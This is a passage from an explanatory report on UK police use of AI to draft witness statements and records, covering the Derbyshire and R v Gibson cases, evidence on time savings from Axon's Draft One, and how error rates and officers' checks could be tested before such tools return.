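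A review does not mean that any conviction was wrong. The reports do not give the number of convictions involved or say that a court has overturned any of them. But a review could reopen a case that the victims thought was over, even if they told the truth throughout.

Some reports say the detective was suspended, but the force said it had removed the officer from frontline duties, a measure that allows an officer to continue working. Thorne reported on 25 August that no one had been charged.

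On 22 October, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates the most serious allegations against police, announced a separate investigation into a senior Derbyshire detective's decisions. TechSpot, citing a BBC report, says Derbyshire police voluntarily referred the case on 23 June after an internal review of the detective's use of AI. The IOPC began investigating in August.

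The detective allegedly used Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions during criminal investigations. The detective is also accused of entering sensitive operational and personal information about cases into it, which the force's rules prohibited. The IOPC is examining the period from May 2025, when Derbyshire approved Copilot, to June 2026.

Senior investigators keep records of their decisions and the reasons for them. Defence lawyers can examine these records at trial for flaws in the investigation, according to Daily News' *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*. If Copilot supplied the reasons, the record might contain a sensible justification that the detective never considered when making the decision. Such a record could mislead a court about why police pursued one suspect and not another, even if every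 fact in it were correct.

The two Derbyshire investigations both concern an unnamed detective's use of AI in the same force, but they appear to involve different officers. Daily News identifies the officer in the IOPC case as a detective chief inspector and says that a different officer is accused of generating evidence. Its report is only a brief online summary, but the difference between the allegations supports its account.

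| | Officer accused of creating evidence | Senior detective |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating body | Derbyshire Constabulary | IOPC |
| Main allegation | Used AI to create evidence in several cases | Used Copilot to make and justify decisions |
| Suspected offence or misconduct | Perverting the course of justice | Gross misconduct |
| Last reported position | No charges by 25 August 2026 | No finding by 23 October 2026 |

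The senior detective has received a gross misconduct notice. This means the officer faces an allegation that could lead to dismissal if proved, but it is not a finding of misconduct. No outcome of either investigation was public by early December 2026.

Daily News also mentions a Gloucestershire police staff member who was dismissed for repeatedly bypassing security restrictions to use AI chatbots for police work. It does not say whether any of the chatbots' output reached a case file.

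### The "tear-jerking" statement in *R v Gibson*

*R v Gibson* provides much stronger evidence of deliberate slanting than the anonymous claims about Derbyshire, because the officer's instructions to Copilot are public. A judge sentenced Jerome Gibson to 44 months in prison after he pleaded guilty to inflicting grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a bladed article and two offences of damaging property. When Gibson sought permission to appeal against the sentence, one of his grounds was that the prosecution had relied on a victim personal statement that a police officer had prepared using AI.

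According to Dolan and Hill, the officer uploaded a transcript of the victim's interview to Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". The officer wanted it to focus on the knife offence but also cover the abuse as a whole, and to meet the higher harm category for sentencing. The officer then quoted from the sentencing guideline and told Copilot that the goal was "the highest sentence" and a "tear-jerking" statement that would make a judge weep.

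Sentencing guidelines in England and Wales generally ask judges to place an offence in a category based on how much harm it caused and how blameworthy the offender was. The category gives the judge a starting point and a range of possible sentences. The officer chose the category first, then asked Copilot for a statement that would justify it.

Copilot's text drew on what the victim had said, but the Court of Appeal thought it read very much like an exercise in rhetoric or advocacy. The judges called the officer's use of AI "deplorable" and said that nobody should ever rely on a statement prepared this way in a criminal case. By then, the officer was no longer on frontline duties and was under investigation over this case and others.

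The Court of Appeal still rejected Gibson's argument about the statement, because it found that the statement had not increased his sentence. The sentencing judge had recognised what kind of document it was and had used only two facts from it, that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he intended to kill her. The court was satisfied that she had said both things in her interview.

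This result is compatible with the court's warning. Although the sentencing judge had relied on part of the statement, both facts came from the interview and did not depend on Copilot's version of what the victim had said. The court could therefore condemn the document without dismissing the victim's own evidence. In future, prosecutors could avoid the difficulty by withdrawing such a statement and taking a new one from the victim.

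Gibson was also fortunate that the statement was so obviously written to persuade. If the officer had asked for restrained language that placed the harm just inside the higher category, the sentencing judge might not have noticed anything unusual. The order and emphasis of the facts could then have made them seem more serious, and it would have been much harder to show afterwards that this had affected the sentence.

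The officer may have harmed the victim's interests too. The judge set aside most of the document, and a reader could not easily tell which expressions of distress were hers.

*Gibson* resembles the allegations against the Derbyshire detective accused of creating evidence, who is also said to have used AI for victims' statements in several cases. But Dolan and Hill do not name the officer in *Gibson* or the force, and none of the published reports on Derbyshire identifies the detective as that officer.

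### Why an accuracy test would miss deliberate slanting

The West Midlands error and the *Gibson* statement need different remedies. Copilot gave the West Midlands officers a false answer about Maccabi's past matches. In *Gibson*, Copilot largely did what the officer wanted, but the request itself was improper.

An accuracy test could have shown West Midlands Police how often Copilot invents events when officers use it for research, and which of its mistakes people are likely to miss. TechSpot describes an AI-generated police report in Utah in which an officer turned into a frog, because the software had picked up dialogue from a Disney film. Someone caught that error before the report was submitted. Copilot's invented West Ham match was far more plausible, and it reached the advisory group.

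The same test might have scored the *Gibson* statement well. The balaclava and the victim's fear of being killed were both in the interview, so a tester would have marked those details as correct. The test might not penalise emotive wording or facts chosen to reach a particular sentencing category. A more capable model could make the problem worse by following a slanted instruction more skilfully, without the invented details that might expose the slant.

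People can also slant a statement without AI. Dolan and Hill cite *JD Wetherspoon plc v Harris*, a 2013 civil case in which the judge, Briggs, criticised the use of witness statements to present arguments. He found that the argumentative parts of the statement in the case were an abuse and should be struck out. Dolan and Hill also explain that lawyers may help witnesses draft their statements, check that they are complete and suggest relevant facts to cover.

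AI lets an officer slant a statement more quickly and without being a persuasive writer. It can also leave better evidence of what happened, if police keep a record of their exchange with it. An officer who exaggerates a statement by hand may leave nothing to show that this was deliberate, but the instructions in *Gibson* made the purpose unmistakable. Thorne suggests that defence lawyers ask what information police gave an AI system, what it produced, and whether anyone added, removed or altered anything.

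Most requests will be less blatant than the one in *Gibson*. An officer who asks a tool to "focus on the knife" may want to leave out irrelevant material or to make the offence look worse. A reviewer might not be able to tell which from the words alone, and would have to compare the draft with the whole interview to look for facts the tool left out or made more prominent, including any that helped the defendant.

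Error and bias can also reinforce each other. An officer who wants a particular result has less reason to question an invented detail that supports it. A request for the most moving statement possible may lead a model to exaggerate, even if the officer did not want anything made up. Testers could study this by giving a tool both slanted and neutral requests, but this would not show how often officers make slanted requests in real cases.

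Murray cited the West Midlands error when he explained his concerns in June. Assessing commercial tools would address that kind of failure, but it would not by itself prevent an officer from misusing a tool that had passed. A product with fixed instructions, like ADA, would remove the easiest way to request a slanted draft, although the officer could still change the emphasis while editing.

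## Does AI drafting save police time?

Independent research so far gives little reason to expect AI drafting to save police much time. The government expects AI to free up millions of hours a year, but it based that estimate mainly on other tasks, such as redacting files. The best measurements come from the United States, where officers use AI to draft a different kind of document.

### Where the six million hours come from

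In its January 2026 white paper, the UK government forecast that PoliceAI would free up six million police hours a year, equivalent to 3,000 full-time staff. At the centre's launch in June, Jones called this "3,000 extra officers" in *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. Ministers expect to reach the total by 2028, according to Police Professional's *Government says PoliceAI could save 6 million officer hours a year* (2026).

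A footnote to the white paper explains the method. Officials estimated the average number of hours saved per pound spent on AI projects already running in police forces, then multiplied this by the planned spending. They did not publish the average, but if they applied it to the whole £115 million for AI and automation, it works out at about three minutes of police time a year for each pound.

Most of those projects involved redacting files or sorting them by importance. The UK government called its estimate a "rough approximation of magnitude", partly because forces start from different positions and chief constables can decide how to use any time saved. Hoskins and van Ark (2026), of the Productivity Institute at the University of Manchester, describe the expected savings as "unmapped and unproven".

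The white paper lists disclosure, CCTV analysis, case files, crime recording, translation and transcription as the centre's first priorities, but does not mention drafting witness statements. A tool that prepares case files might draft some of them, but the Home Office's plans in *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* don't specify this.

The pause puts little of the government's six-million-hour target at risk, because statement drafting could supply only a small part of those hours. If a tool saved 20 minutes on every statement, police would have to use it for 18 million statements a year to reach the target, or about 420,000 per force. The largest force outside London records just over 300,000 crimes a year. A serious case can produce a lot of statements, though many crimes produce none.

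The UK government calculated that software for redacting video and audio could save officers up to 60% of the time they spend on the task, or 11,000 working days a month across England and Wales. At 7.5 hours a day, that is about a million hours a year. The government assumed that every force would adopt the software and reorganise the work around it.

The official figure closest to statement-taking is for transcription, which is a simpler task than turning a recording into a witness's statement. A national programme against organised exploitation estimates that its transcription tool has saved investigators more than 33,000 hours to date.

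### Draft One and the 82% claim

Axon, which makes body-worn cameras, announced Draft One in April 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a large language model turns the transcript into a report. The officer first enters the type of incident, how serious it was and whether anyone was arrested. Axon's researchers explain in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* that their system does not give these details to the model, so that the draft reflects only the recording.

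If the recording lacks something the report needs, the model leaves a marked gap. The officer has to deal with every gap before continuing, then sign the edited report. These steps use up some of the time the software saves.

Axon publicised a claim that Draft One cut report-writing time by 82%. The figure came from the police department in Fort Collins, Colorado, and Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* traces it to officers' own estimates. The department told the broadcaster KQED that reports took an average of eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, a saving of 65%. In Axon's research, users estimated that they saved about 22 minutes per report, or 42%.

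Axon (2025) quotes an officer in Lafayette, Indiana, who watched the software draft a report almost immediately that would have taken 25 to 30 minutes to write. That comparison leaves out the time needed to turn the draft into a finished report.

### The Manchester trial

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI drafting saves time at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, a city of about 115,000 people. The researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They registered their planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards. The officers submitted 755 reports during the trial, and the department's records system logged when they opened each report and when they sent it to a supervisor.

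Officers with Draft One did not finish their reports significantly faster. In the main analysis, their reports took an average of 30 minutes less, but the true effect could have been anything from a saving of about 107 minutes to a loss of 48. A small number of very long reports distorted the averages. When the researchers left out the longest 5%, Draft One users were about three minutes slower, also not a significant difference.

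Another version of the analysis, which used logarithms to reduce the influence of extreme times, put the saving at about 2%, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. A modest saving is therefore possible, but the trial's results are very hard to reconcile with a saving of 82%, or even 42%. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many officers already use templates for common incidents, so they have less to type. Officers must also enter details of every person they spoke to and every item they seized, so the narrative is only part of the report. The trial timed the whole report, so a faster narrative could have made little difference to the total. If an officer opened a report and then left to answer a call, the recorded time would also have included the time away.

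This was an early result from one department. Its officers had received little more than a 17-minute training video, and Draft One ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

### What later studies found

The Manchester trial still appears to be the only randomised test of how long officers take with such a tool. Later evidence on time comes mostly from police departments' own experience. The police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial that ended in early 2025. According to the digital rights group EFF, the deputy chief had hoped for significant time savings but found that reviewing the drafts reduced them. In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams said more departments had since found no time savings in their own use of the tool.

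Police departments have reported different results. Officers in Campbell, California, told their captain that Draft One had saved about 50 hours in its first month, KQED reported. Officers in Lafayette had praised Draft One, but in July 2026 the technology blog Techdirt, summarising a Forbes investigation, reported that a newer Axon product, Form One, slowed them down. Axon replied that Lafayette had been using an early version.

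Officers' impressions of time saved are less reliable than measurements. Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, surveyed officers after the Manchester trial, and 48% of those who had used Draft One said it saved them time. Adams attributes this to confirmation bias, since officers wanted the tool to work. That may be part of the explanation, but some of them could have been right, because the average saving can be zero when some officers save time and others lose it.

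A 2026 experiment gives little support to the idea that AI could still save time later in the process by reducing the number of reports supervisors send back for revision. Adams and colleagues had suggested this in 2024. In the experiment, Adams and other researchers asked 92 senior officers to assess reports from a set of 80 without telling them which involved AI. The officers approved only about 22% of the reports, whether or not the writer had used AI.

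They also rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate. According to Adams, quoted in an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) article opposing AI-written police reports, the difference was equivalent to moving a report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. Axon's own blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports was more favourable, but it did not score accuracy. Its 24 experts preferred the terminology and coherence of the AI-assisted reports and found no significant difference in completeness, neutrality or objectivity.

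Hundreds of American departments now use Draft One, but in December Fradella and White still described the early evidence on AI report writing as unpromising (*AI is writing police reports*, 2026). They mention a pilot in Warren, Michigan, where officers had to write as little as 10% of some narratives themselves. The 10% figure shows how much typing a tool can replace, but not how long officers spend checking the text.

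### A witness statement is a different document

The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains that an American incident report sets out what a particular officer did and observed. A witness statement gives someone else's account, so the officer can't correct it from first-hand memory, and the witness must check it too.

These differences could make the saving larger or smaller. An MG11 involves less of the data entry that took longer than writing the narrative in Manchester, so faster drafting should have more effect on the total time. But witness interviews can be long, and the ACLU cites customer reports that Draft One performs worse on longer ones. The arrest statements that Essex and Kent drafted with it are much closer to an American police report.

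American timings also leave out most of the disclosure work required in England and Wales. EFF reported in July 2025 that Draft One did not keep its drafts. An English force that has to keep, list and perhaps redact its drafts can't expect the same timings.

Hertfordshire offers the only published British figures, and its officers took longer with ADA than without it.

### When the saving disappears

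The table shows how checking can cancel out the time saved in typing. The minutes are illustrative, not measured. They assume a 30-minute recorded interview in every case, which is not included in the totals. The disclosure time is an average that allows for cases that never reach court.

| Minutes per statement | Officer writes it | AI draft, checked from memory | AI draft, checked against the whole recording |
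|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, or waiting for the draft | 35 | 3 | 3 |
| Listening to the recording | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Correcting the draft | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Going through it with the witness | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Keeping and listing drafts for disclosure | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **40** | **23** | **53** |

An officer who checks the draft from memory saves 17 minutes. Each minute spent listening to the recording reduces that saving by a minute, so an officer who replays a little over half the interview saves no time. Playing the whole recording at one and a half times normal speed would take 20 minutes, and the officer would finish three minutes later than if they had written the statement unaided.

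The quicker check might miss a serious error. Fradella and White describe an Australian test, reported in October 2026, in which Draft One wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. On the recording, she said there had been no threats. The false sentence would have seemed plausible in a report about a firearm, but an officer caught it by going back to the footage.

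A more accurate model would reduce the time spent on corrections, but not necessarily on listening. If corrections took two minutes instead of ten, the total with a full check would still be 45 minutes. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) found a similar problem in medicine. Three doctors reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases and rated them about as good as their own, but reported no significant time saving because they remained responsible for the reports and had to verify everything. The study was very small and relied on the doctors' impressions, but police officers have much the same responsibility to check what AI drafts for them.

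Linking each sentence of the draft to the recording would help officers find invented details faster, but they would still have to go through the rest of the interview to find omissions.

The comparison is also a little unfair to AI, because officers who write statements themselves don't normally check them against a recording, and often there isn't one. If a force required a full check in both cases, the officer's total would rise to 70 minutes and the AI draft would again be 17 minutes faster. Much of the time AI appears to add is therefore spent on a check that officers' own statements don't normally get, even though research has found plenty of errors in them.

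Officers who write slowly would save more time. An officer who needs 60 minutes to type a statement would take 65 in total, so an AI draft would save 12 minutes even with a full check. This fits the enthusiasm of the Hertfordshire officers who found writing difficult. A force might do better to offer a drafting tool only to officers who need it than to buy one for everybody.

### What else could justify the tools?

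*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, a paper by Axon researchers, states that American officers spend up to 40% of their time on reports. It cites a survey published in 1992, so the figure is weak evidence about policing today, but few officers would dispute that paperwork is a heavy burden.

Courts in England and Wales also have a long backlog of cases. Faster statements could get a file to prosecutors sooner, and a defendant who sees the evidence earlier may plead guilty earlier. The Home Office expects AI to increase early guilty pleas, but its example at PoliceAI's launch was a kidnapping case in which software reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours. Faster drafting would not add judges or courtrooms. Hoskins and van Ark warn that technology raises productivity only when it addresses the right bottleneck.

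The case for taking statements promptly is stronger. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird explain that Hertfordshire uses video calls partly because a victim of domestic abuse may withdraw a complaint while waiting to give a statement. A draft that is ready within minutes could help the officer finish before that happens, and witnesses can check it while they remember the interview well. These benefits might justify the tool even if it saved no time. But officers can also take statements by video without AI, so a fair test would compare video statements taken with and without it.

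However, officers may remember less about cases they have not written up themselves. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Virginia, told RTI International that one of the worst outcomes would be an officer testifying, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it." Poorer recall matters most for officers' own statements about an arrest or search, because the evidence is what they remember.

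In the same discussion, Adams suggested using AI only for the middle of the task. The officer would start with notes, an outline or a spoken account, have the model put it into good English, and then edit every sentence. This would keep the officer involved but save less time than forces hoped.

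## What would a tool have to prove before police could use it again?

Murray wanted any AI used in criminal justice to be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt", which is the standard of proof for a conviction. Juries and magistrates apply it at the end of a trial, when they decide whether all the evidence together makes them sure of the defendant's guilt. They don't have to be sure of every detail, so a jury can convict someone of burglary even if it thinks a neighbour got the colour of the getaway car wrong.

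The phrase therefore sets no error rate for a drafting tool. If it required every line of a statement to be free of reasonable doubt, officers would not meet that standard either, since all 15 handwritten statements that Milne and colleagues examined differed from what the witness had said.

To make the standard measurable, PoliceAI would first have to decide which errors count. It might count invented details that could affect an identification, the charge or the sentence, but not spelling mistakes. It would also have to decide whether to count all errors in the tool's draft or only those that remain when the witness signs. Then it could set a maximum error rate and say how confident testers must be that a tool stays below it.

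### What a small error rate does to a case

Suppose 2% of statements contain an invented detail. This figure is illustrative, because nobody has published a real one for ADA or any similar tool. Each statement then has a 98% chance of containing no invented detail. In a case with 12 statements, the chance that none contains one is 0.98 to the power of 12, or about 78%, which leaves about a 22% chance that at least one does.

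If officers check every draft and catch nine inventions in ten, the rate in signed statements falls to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one in the case falls to about 2.4%. A tool with a tenth of the errors would produce the same result with no check, so in this example the officer's check matters as much as the software.

The calculation assumes that an error in one statement does not make an error in another more likely. Real errors may cluster, because witnesses to the same incident may share a dialect the tool handles badly or describe the same confusing sequence of events. Clustering would reduce the number of cases with any error but put more errors in each affected case. At the extreme, 2% of cases would have an invention in all 12 statements, and the rest would have none.

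### How many statements would testers need?

A short run of good results proves little about rare errors. A tool that invented something in 1 in 1,000 statements would still have about a 5% chance of producing 3,000 in a row without an invention. Testers who checked 3,000 statements and found no inventions could therefore be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. If they found one, they would need to check about 4,700 statements in total to reach the same conclusion.

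The table applies the same arithmetic to other illustrative rates.

| Statements with an invented detail | Chance of at least one in a 12-statement case | Error-free statements needed to show the rate is lower, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | About 150 |
| 1% | 11% | About 300 |
| 0.2% | 2.4% | About 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | About 3,000 |

The published British tests are much smaller. The Hertfordshire evaluators analysed 14 statements by ADA, and Essex and Kent checked Draft One's reports on 20 past cases. A test of 3,000 would be expensive but possible. If each interview lasted 30 minutes, listening to all of them once would take 1,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. A national centre could afford that for a widely used product, but it would not be sensible for each of the 43 forces to do it separately.

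A tool could instead have to show that it makes fewer errors than officers do, which is much easier to prove because officers make so many. Suppose officers added an unsupported detail to half of their statements and a tool did so in a tenth. Comparing about 25 statements from each would probably be enough to detect the difference. Half is a reasonable assumption for officers, since 13 of Milne and colleagues' 15 statements contained details the witness had never mentioned.

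A tool could easily outperform officers working from the same interviews and still put an invented detail in one statement in ten. The argument for allowing it would be that courts already receive worse statements from officers. The argument against is that a widely used product would repeat its typical mistakes across the country, and that readers might trust its fluent drafts more than they should. A sensible assessment would report both the tool's own error rate and how it compares with those officers.

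### Why drafts are hard to mark

Anyone testing for invented details can check the draft against the recording. If the draft mentions brown hair and nobody on the recording does, the draft is wrong. Omissions are harder to test for because a statement has to leave things out, and experienced officers may disagree about what matters. A victim's new partner may be irrelevant in one case and a witness in another. Calder and colleagues describe this as a lack of "ground truth", an agreed right answer to compare the output with. Developers of software that sorts items into categories normally have one.

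There is also no agreement on how to test language models for policing, or on who should decide. Calder and colleagues cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), which found that many did not validly measure what they were meant to. Results can also depend on who or what does the marking. People tend to judge how readable a text is and how closely it resembles a good human example, while automated scores mostly measure qualities such as coherence and relevance. Testers sometimes use one language model to mark another's work, but the marking model has its own biases.

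Common automated scores can miss a serious error. ROUGE, which developers often use for summaries, measures how much of a reference text reappears in the output. "He did not threaten me" and "He did threaten me" differ by only one word, so ROUGE can score them as similar despite their opposite meanings. BERTScore compares meaning instead of exact wording, but Ogbonna and colleagues warn that it too measures similarity, not how an error could affect a case.

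A language model's output varies between runs, so testers also need to run the tool more than once on some of the interviews. They still need interviews with different witnesses, because 100 drafts from one interview would only show how the tool handles that witness's account.

Software updates are another difficulty, because 3,000 error-free statements from one version don't show that the next version is as reliable. PoliceAI could test the tool on the same set of recorded interviews after each update. It would need to keep that set private, since Calder and colleagues warn that test material can leak into the data developers use to train models, and a good score then means little.

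A tool can also have a low average error rate but a high rate for a few speakers. Suppose a tool invents details in 1 statement in 1,000 overall, but all of those errors come from a group that gives 5% of statements, such as people with a particular dialect or a learning difficulty. The rate within that group would be 1 in 50. A test of 3,000 statements would include only about 150 from the group, and even if none of those contained inventions, testers could say with 95% confidence only that the group's rate was below about 2%. They would have to recruit many more of these speakers to show that the tool worked as well for them as for everyone else.

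Human interpreters and translators can get accreditation through a national police scheme, and Calder and colleagues point out that evidence translated by an unaccredited tool may not carry the same weight in court. They still expect translation to be one of the easier tasks to test, because researchers have measured its quality for much longer.

### The November 2025 workshop

At a workshop in November 2025, police, officials, academics and companies tried to work out what such tests should involve. PROBabLE Futures, the university project that mapped police AI tools, ran the day-and-a-half event with the NPCC and the Home Office. Participants discussed four uses of language models and tried a working system for each in a hackathon.

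In the first scenario, an officer found a foreign-language audio file on a suspect's phone and used AI to translate and transcribe it. In the second, AI transcribed an interview with a vulnerable victim, and in the third it summarised body-worn video of a public order incident. In the last, an officer taking over an investigation asked a chatbot to summarise the case. None of the systems drafted a witness statement, although the transcription task covered the first half of that process.

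Ogbonna and colleagues published participants' observations and 20 recommendations but no error rates, so the workshop can't show whether any of the four systems was good enough to use. It is useful for what participants noticed when they judged real output. One participant in the transcription exercise said a transcript could be 80% accurate and lack only "ums and ahs", while the errors in a 95% accurate one could be "the difference between a confession and something innocuous". Ogbonna and colleagues recommend giving errors more weight when they could do more harm. By that standard, a tool that often misspelled street names might pass, while one that occasionally dropped the word "not" would fail.

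Participants agreed that experts' work should be the benchmark, though one asked what "good enough" meant even for a person. That benchmark is closer to comparing the tool with officers than to setting a fixed rate such as 1 in 1,000. Ogbonna and colleagues want police to define success before they deploy a tool and to keep measuring it afterwards. If the tool or the way officers use it stops working properly, they think the force should seriously consider taking it offline.

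They also want tests to use real police data wherever the law allows. Invented interviews tend to be too tidy and can hide problems with accents or disordered speech. Few forces will have enough difficult recordings, so the workshop report recommends that PoliceAI set up a shared collection of anonymised or synthetic test material. Independent researchers could design the test while the police supply the sensitive data.

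To limit the harm from early mistakes, live trials should start with crimes such as shoplifting, where the witness is less likely to be upset, and move on to sexual offences only later. Each step needs its own test, because a good result for shoplifting is weak evidence of how a tool will perform in the interviews most likely to cause errors. Consent is another obstacle. A person who agrees to the use of AI can normally withdraw that agreement, and a force might then have to remove the interview from the trial. Ogbonna and colleagues suggest that forces may need a different legal basis, such as necessity for policing, while still telling people clearly how they will use the data.

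The choice of testers also matters. One participant raised the possibility of "sabotage by evaluators protecting their jobs", and officers who are keen on a product could be too generous. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend including prosecutors, other lawyers, independent experts and people from affected communities, such as survivors of gender-based violence. A defence lawyer would be particularly useful for testing a drafting tool, because an officer may not notice when a statement omits a fact that helps the suspect.

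According to the report, time savings may not indicate success, because officers may finish quickly by accepting whatever the tool gives them, while slower work at first may mean they are checking it properly. The report recommends that PoliceAI require suppliers to build in deliberate friction, so that officers have to engage with a draft before they can approve it. For a statement, the officer might have to confirm each name, time and description against the recording.

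### Can officers catch nine errors in ten?

*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That 88% fall is close to the nine in ten assumed earlier, but the remaining rate is far higher than a court should accept. Police might catch a smaller share of errors, because a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, whereas a language model's invention usually reads as smoothly as the text around it. *For the record* also reports that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

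Other results are worse. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites research in which medical trainees were only 55% accurate at detecting AI hallucinations, and 44.2% accurate in complex clinical cases. These figures aren't the share of errors caught, because accuracy also depends on how often people wrongly reject correct text, but they suggest that some professional training is not enough. If officers caught half of all inventions, the case with 12 statements would still have about an 11% chance of containing one they missed.

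A wrong suggestion can also mislead someone who would otherwise have been right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

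| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment can't predict how many errors officers would miss, because reading a mammogram takes judgement, whereas an officer with a recording can check for certain whether a witness mentioned a knife. But its results are relevant to the idea, popular in Hertfordshire and at the workshop, that experienced officers should get such tools first. Experience helped the radiologists considerably, yet even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

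People may miss a fluent error without feeling any doubt. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), researchers recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they read AI-generated text, some of it hallucinated. Their brains responded differently to hallucinated and accurate words only when they recognised the hallucination. This was a small laboratory study, but it is a reason to be wary of any procedure that tells officers to check whatever seems wrong, because the errors that matter most may not seem wrong to them.

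Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't solve the problem either. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Awareness of such mistakes was high, and many respondents said they checked AI output, for example against other online sources. The survey didn't measure how many errors they found. An officer can't look up a witness's account online, so the recording is the only independent source for checking a draft statement.

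Checking by both the officer and the witness should catch more inventions than one check alone, but the two are likely to miss the same ones, since a detail that seems natural to the officer will often seem natural to the witness too. If the officer caught 70% of inventions and the witness independently caught 70% of the rest, only 9% would survive. A tester who assumed such independence would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

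PoliceAI could measure the check directly by planting known errors in drafts of mock interviews and counting how many of them officers find. The errors could include missing facts as well as invented ones, and the test could compare officers working from memory with others who have the recording. The test would need to be fairly large, because if officers caught 90 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. The planted errors would also have to be rare, because officers who expect one in every draft will look harder than they would on an ordinary shift. A force would then know whether it can rely on officers to catch errors in drafts, even when they are tired.

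### What PoliceAI plans to test

The Home Office has described the methods of PoliceAI's lab only in general terms. According to *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the lab will assess tools through "testing, validation and benchmarking", and can adjust a model, improve the screens officers use or write guidance on how to instruct the model. It will also work with organisations such as the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies risks from advanced AI. The published plans set no maximum error rate, sample size or standard for officers' checks, so a supplier whose product Murray stopped could not use them to work out what the product had to achieve.

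The government promised independent testing in *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, and said it would build on the approach already used for live facial recognition. That approach is a useful precedent for independence, but it only partly shows how to test a drafting tool. A facial recognition match is either right or wrong, so testers can count false matches and compare the rates for different ethnic groups. They have no equally simple way to count errors in an account that leaves out half of an argument.

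Even after a favourable assessment, the chief constable would still decide whether a force should use a tool. The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* guidance says force policy should set the level of human oversight and quality assurance for each AI tool, and cover what happens if the tool fails and how users can raise concerns. Two forces could therefore check drafts from the same approved tool in very different ways. Since these checks may determine most of the final error rate, PoliceAI would do better to approve a tool together with a specified way of using it.

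PoliceAI's own case-file tool, for which the NPCC announced pilots in 2026 and a national rollout in 2027, will be an early test of PoliceAI's standards. Some of the tool's work is easier to assess than drafting from an interview. If it summarises signed statements, a tester can trace each sentence of the summary to a document. If it checks files for gaps, a tester can remove a form or a signature and see whether the tool flags the omission. But a summary can match a statement and still repeat an invented detail from it.

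PoliceAI is to pilot digital evidence tools in up to 10 forces, and these tools are also due to reach every force in 2027. Jones said the centre would evaluate and scale the tools that showed the most promise. But the government announced both rollout dates before the pilots could have produced results. It has not said what findings would delay either rollout, so it is unclear whether a tool could fail the assessment.

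Transcription may return first, because a transcript is easier to check than a statement: a person can produce a correct version to compare it with. Good results would support the case for a drafting tool, but only for its first stage. Good results for CoPA, the legal and procedural assistant that the College of Policing is evaluating in two forces, would help even less, because testers can check its answers against official sources, which they can't do with a statement.

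### The register promised for autumn

A public register of police AI tools would let outsiders see what testing each tool had been through. PoliceAI is developing it with CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, and the government promised a first version "by the autumn". The Home Office wants the register to include each tool's purpose and risks, and the steps forces took to make sure it was reliable before they used it in operations.

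By early December 2026 there was no sign that PoliceAI had published the register, though it may have released a version quietly or shared one with forces first. Until the public can consult it, people outside policing can't easily find out whether a drafting tool has passed an assessment or which forces have resumed using one.

The register's usefulness will depend on how much detail forces have to give. "Tested for accuracy" could mean a test on 20 past cases or on 3,000 statements. An informative entry would state the version tested, the number and type of interviews, the errors found and how officers checked the drafts. *Beyond Responsible AI*, published by SEBP, a society that promotes the use of research in policing, calls for common reporting standards alongside the register so that forces can compare results and learn whether a tool helps in practice.

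PROBabLE Futures wants the evaluation to be independent and national. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* lists independent evaluation of tools beyond facial recognition among the 26 recommendations in the project's June 2026 mapping report. Independent evaluation would ease PoliceAI's conflict of interest in assessing commercial products while building a tool for closely related work. MPs may also ask for the results. On 25 November, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced an investigation into whether new police technologies are delivering their intended benefits.

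## Which rules govern police use of AI in evidence, and who wants them changed?

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with AI that drafts court statements. In February, Surrey Police and Sussex Police told staff in their *Artificial Intelligence Policy (Surrey and Sussex)* (2026) that no legislation directly referred to the use of AI. Officers who use a drafting tool must instead follow national guidance, force policy and general laws on personal data, equality and criminal evidence. Parliament passed most of those laws before police had such tools.

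### From covenant to force policy

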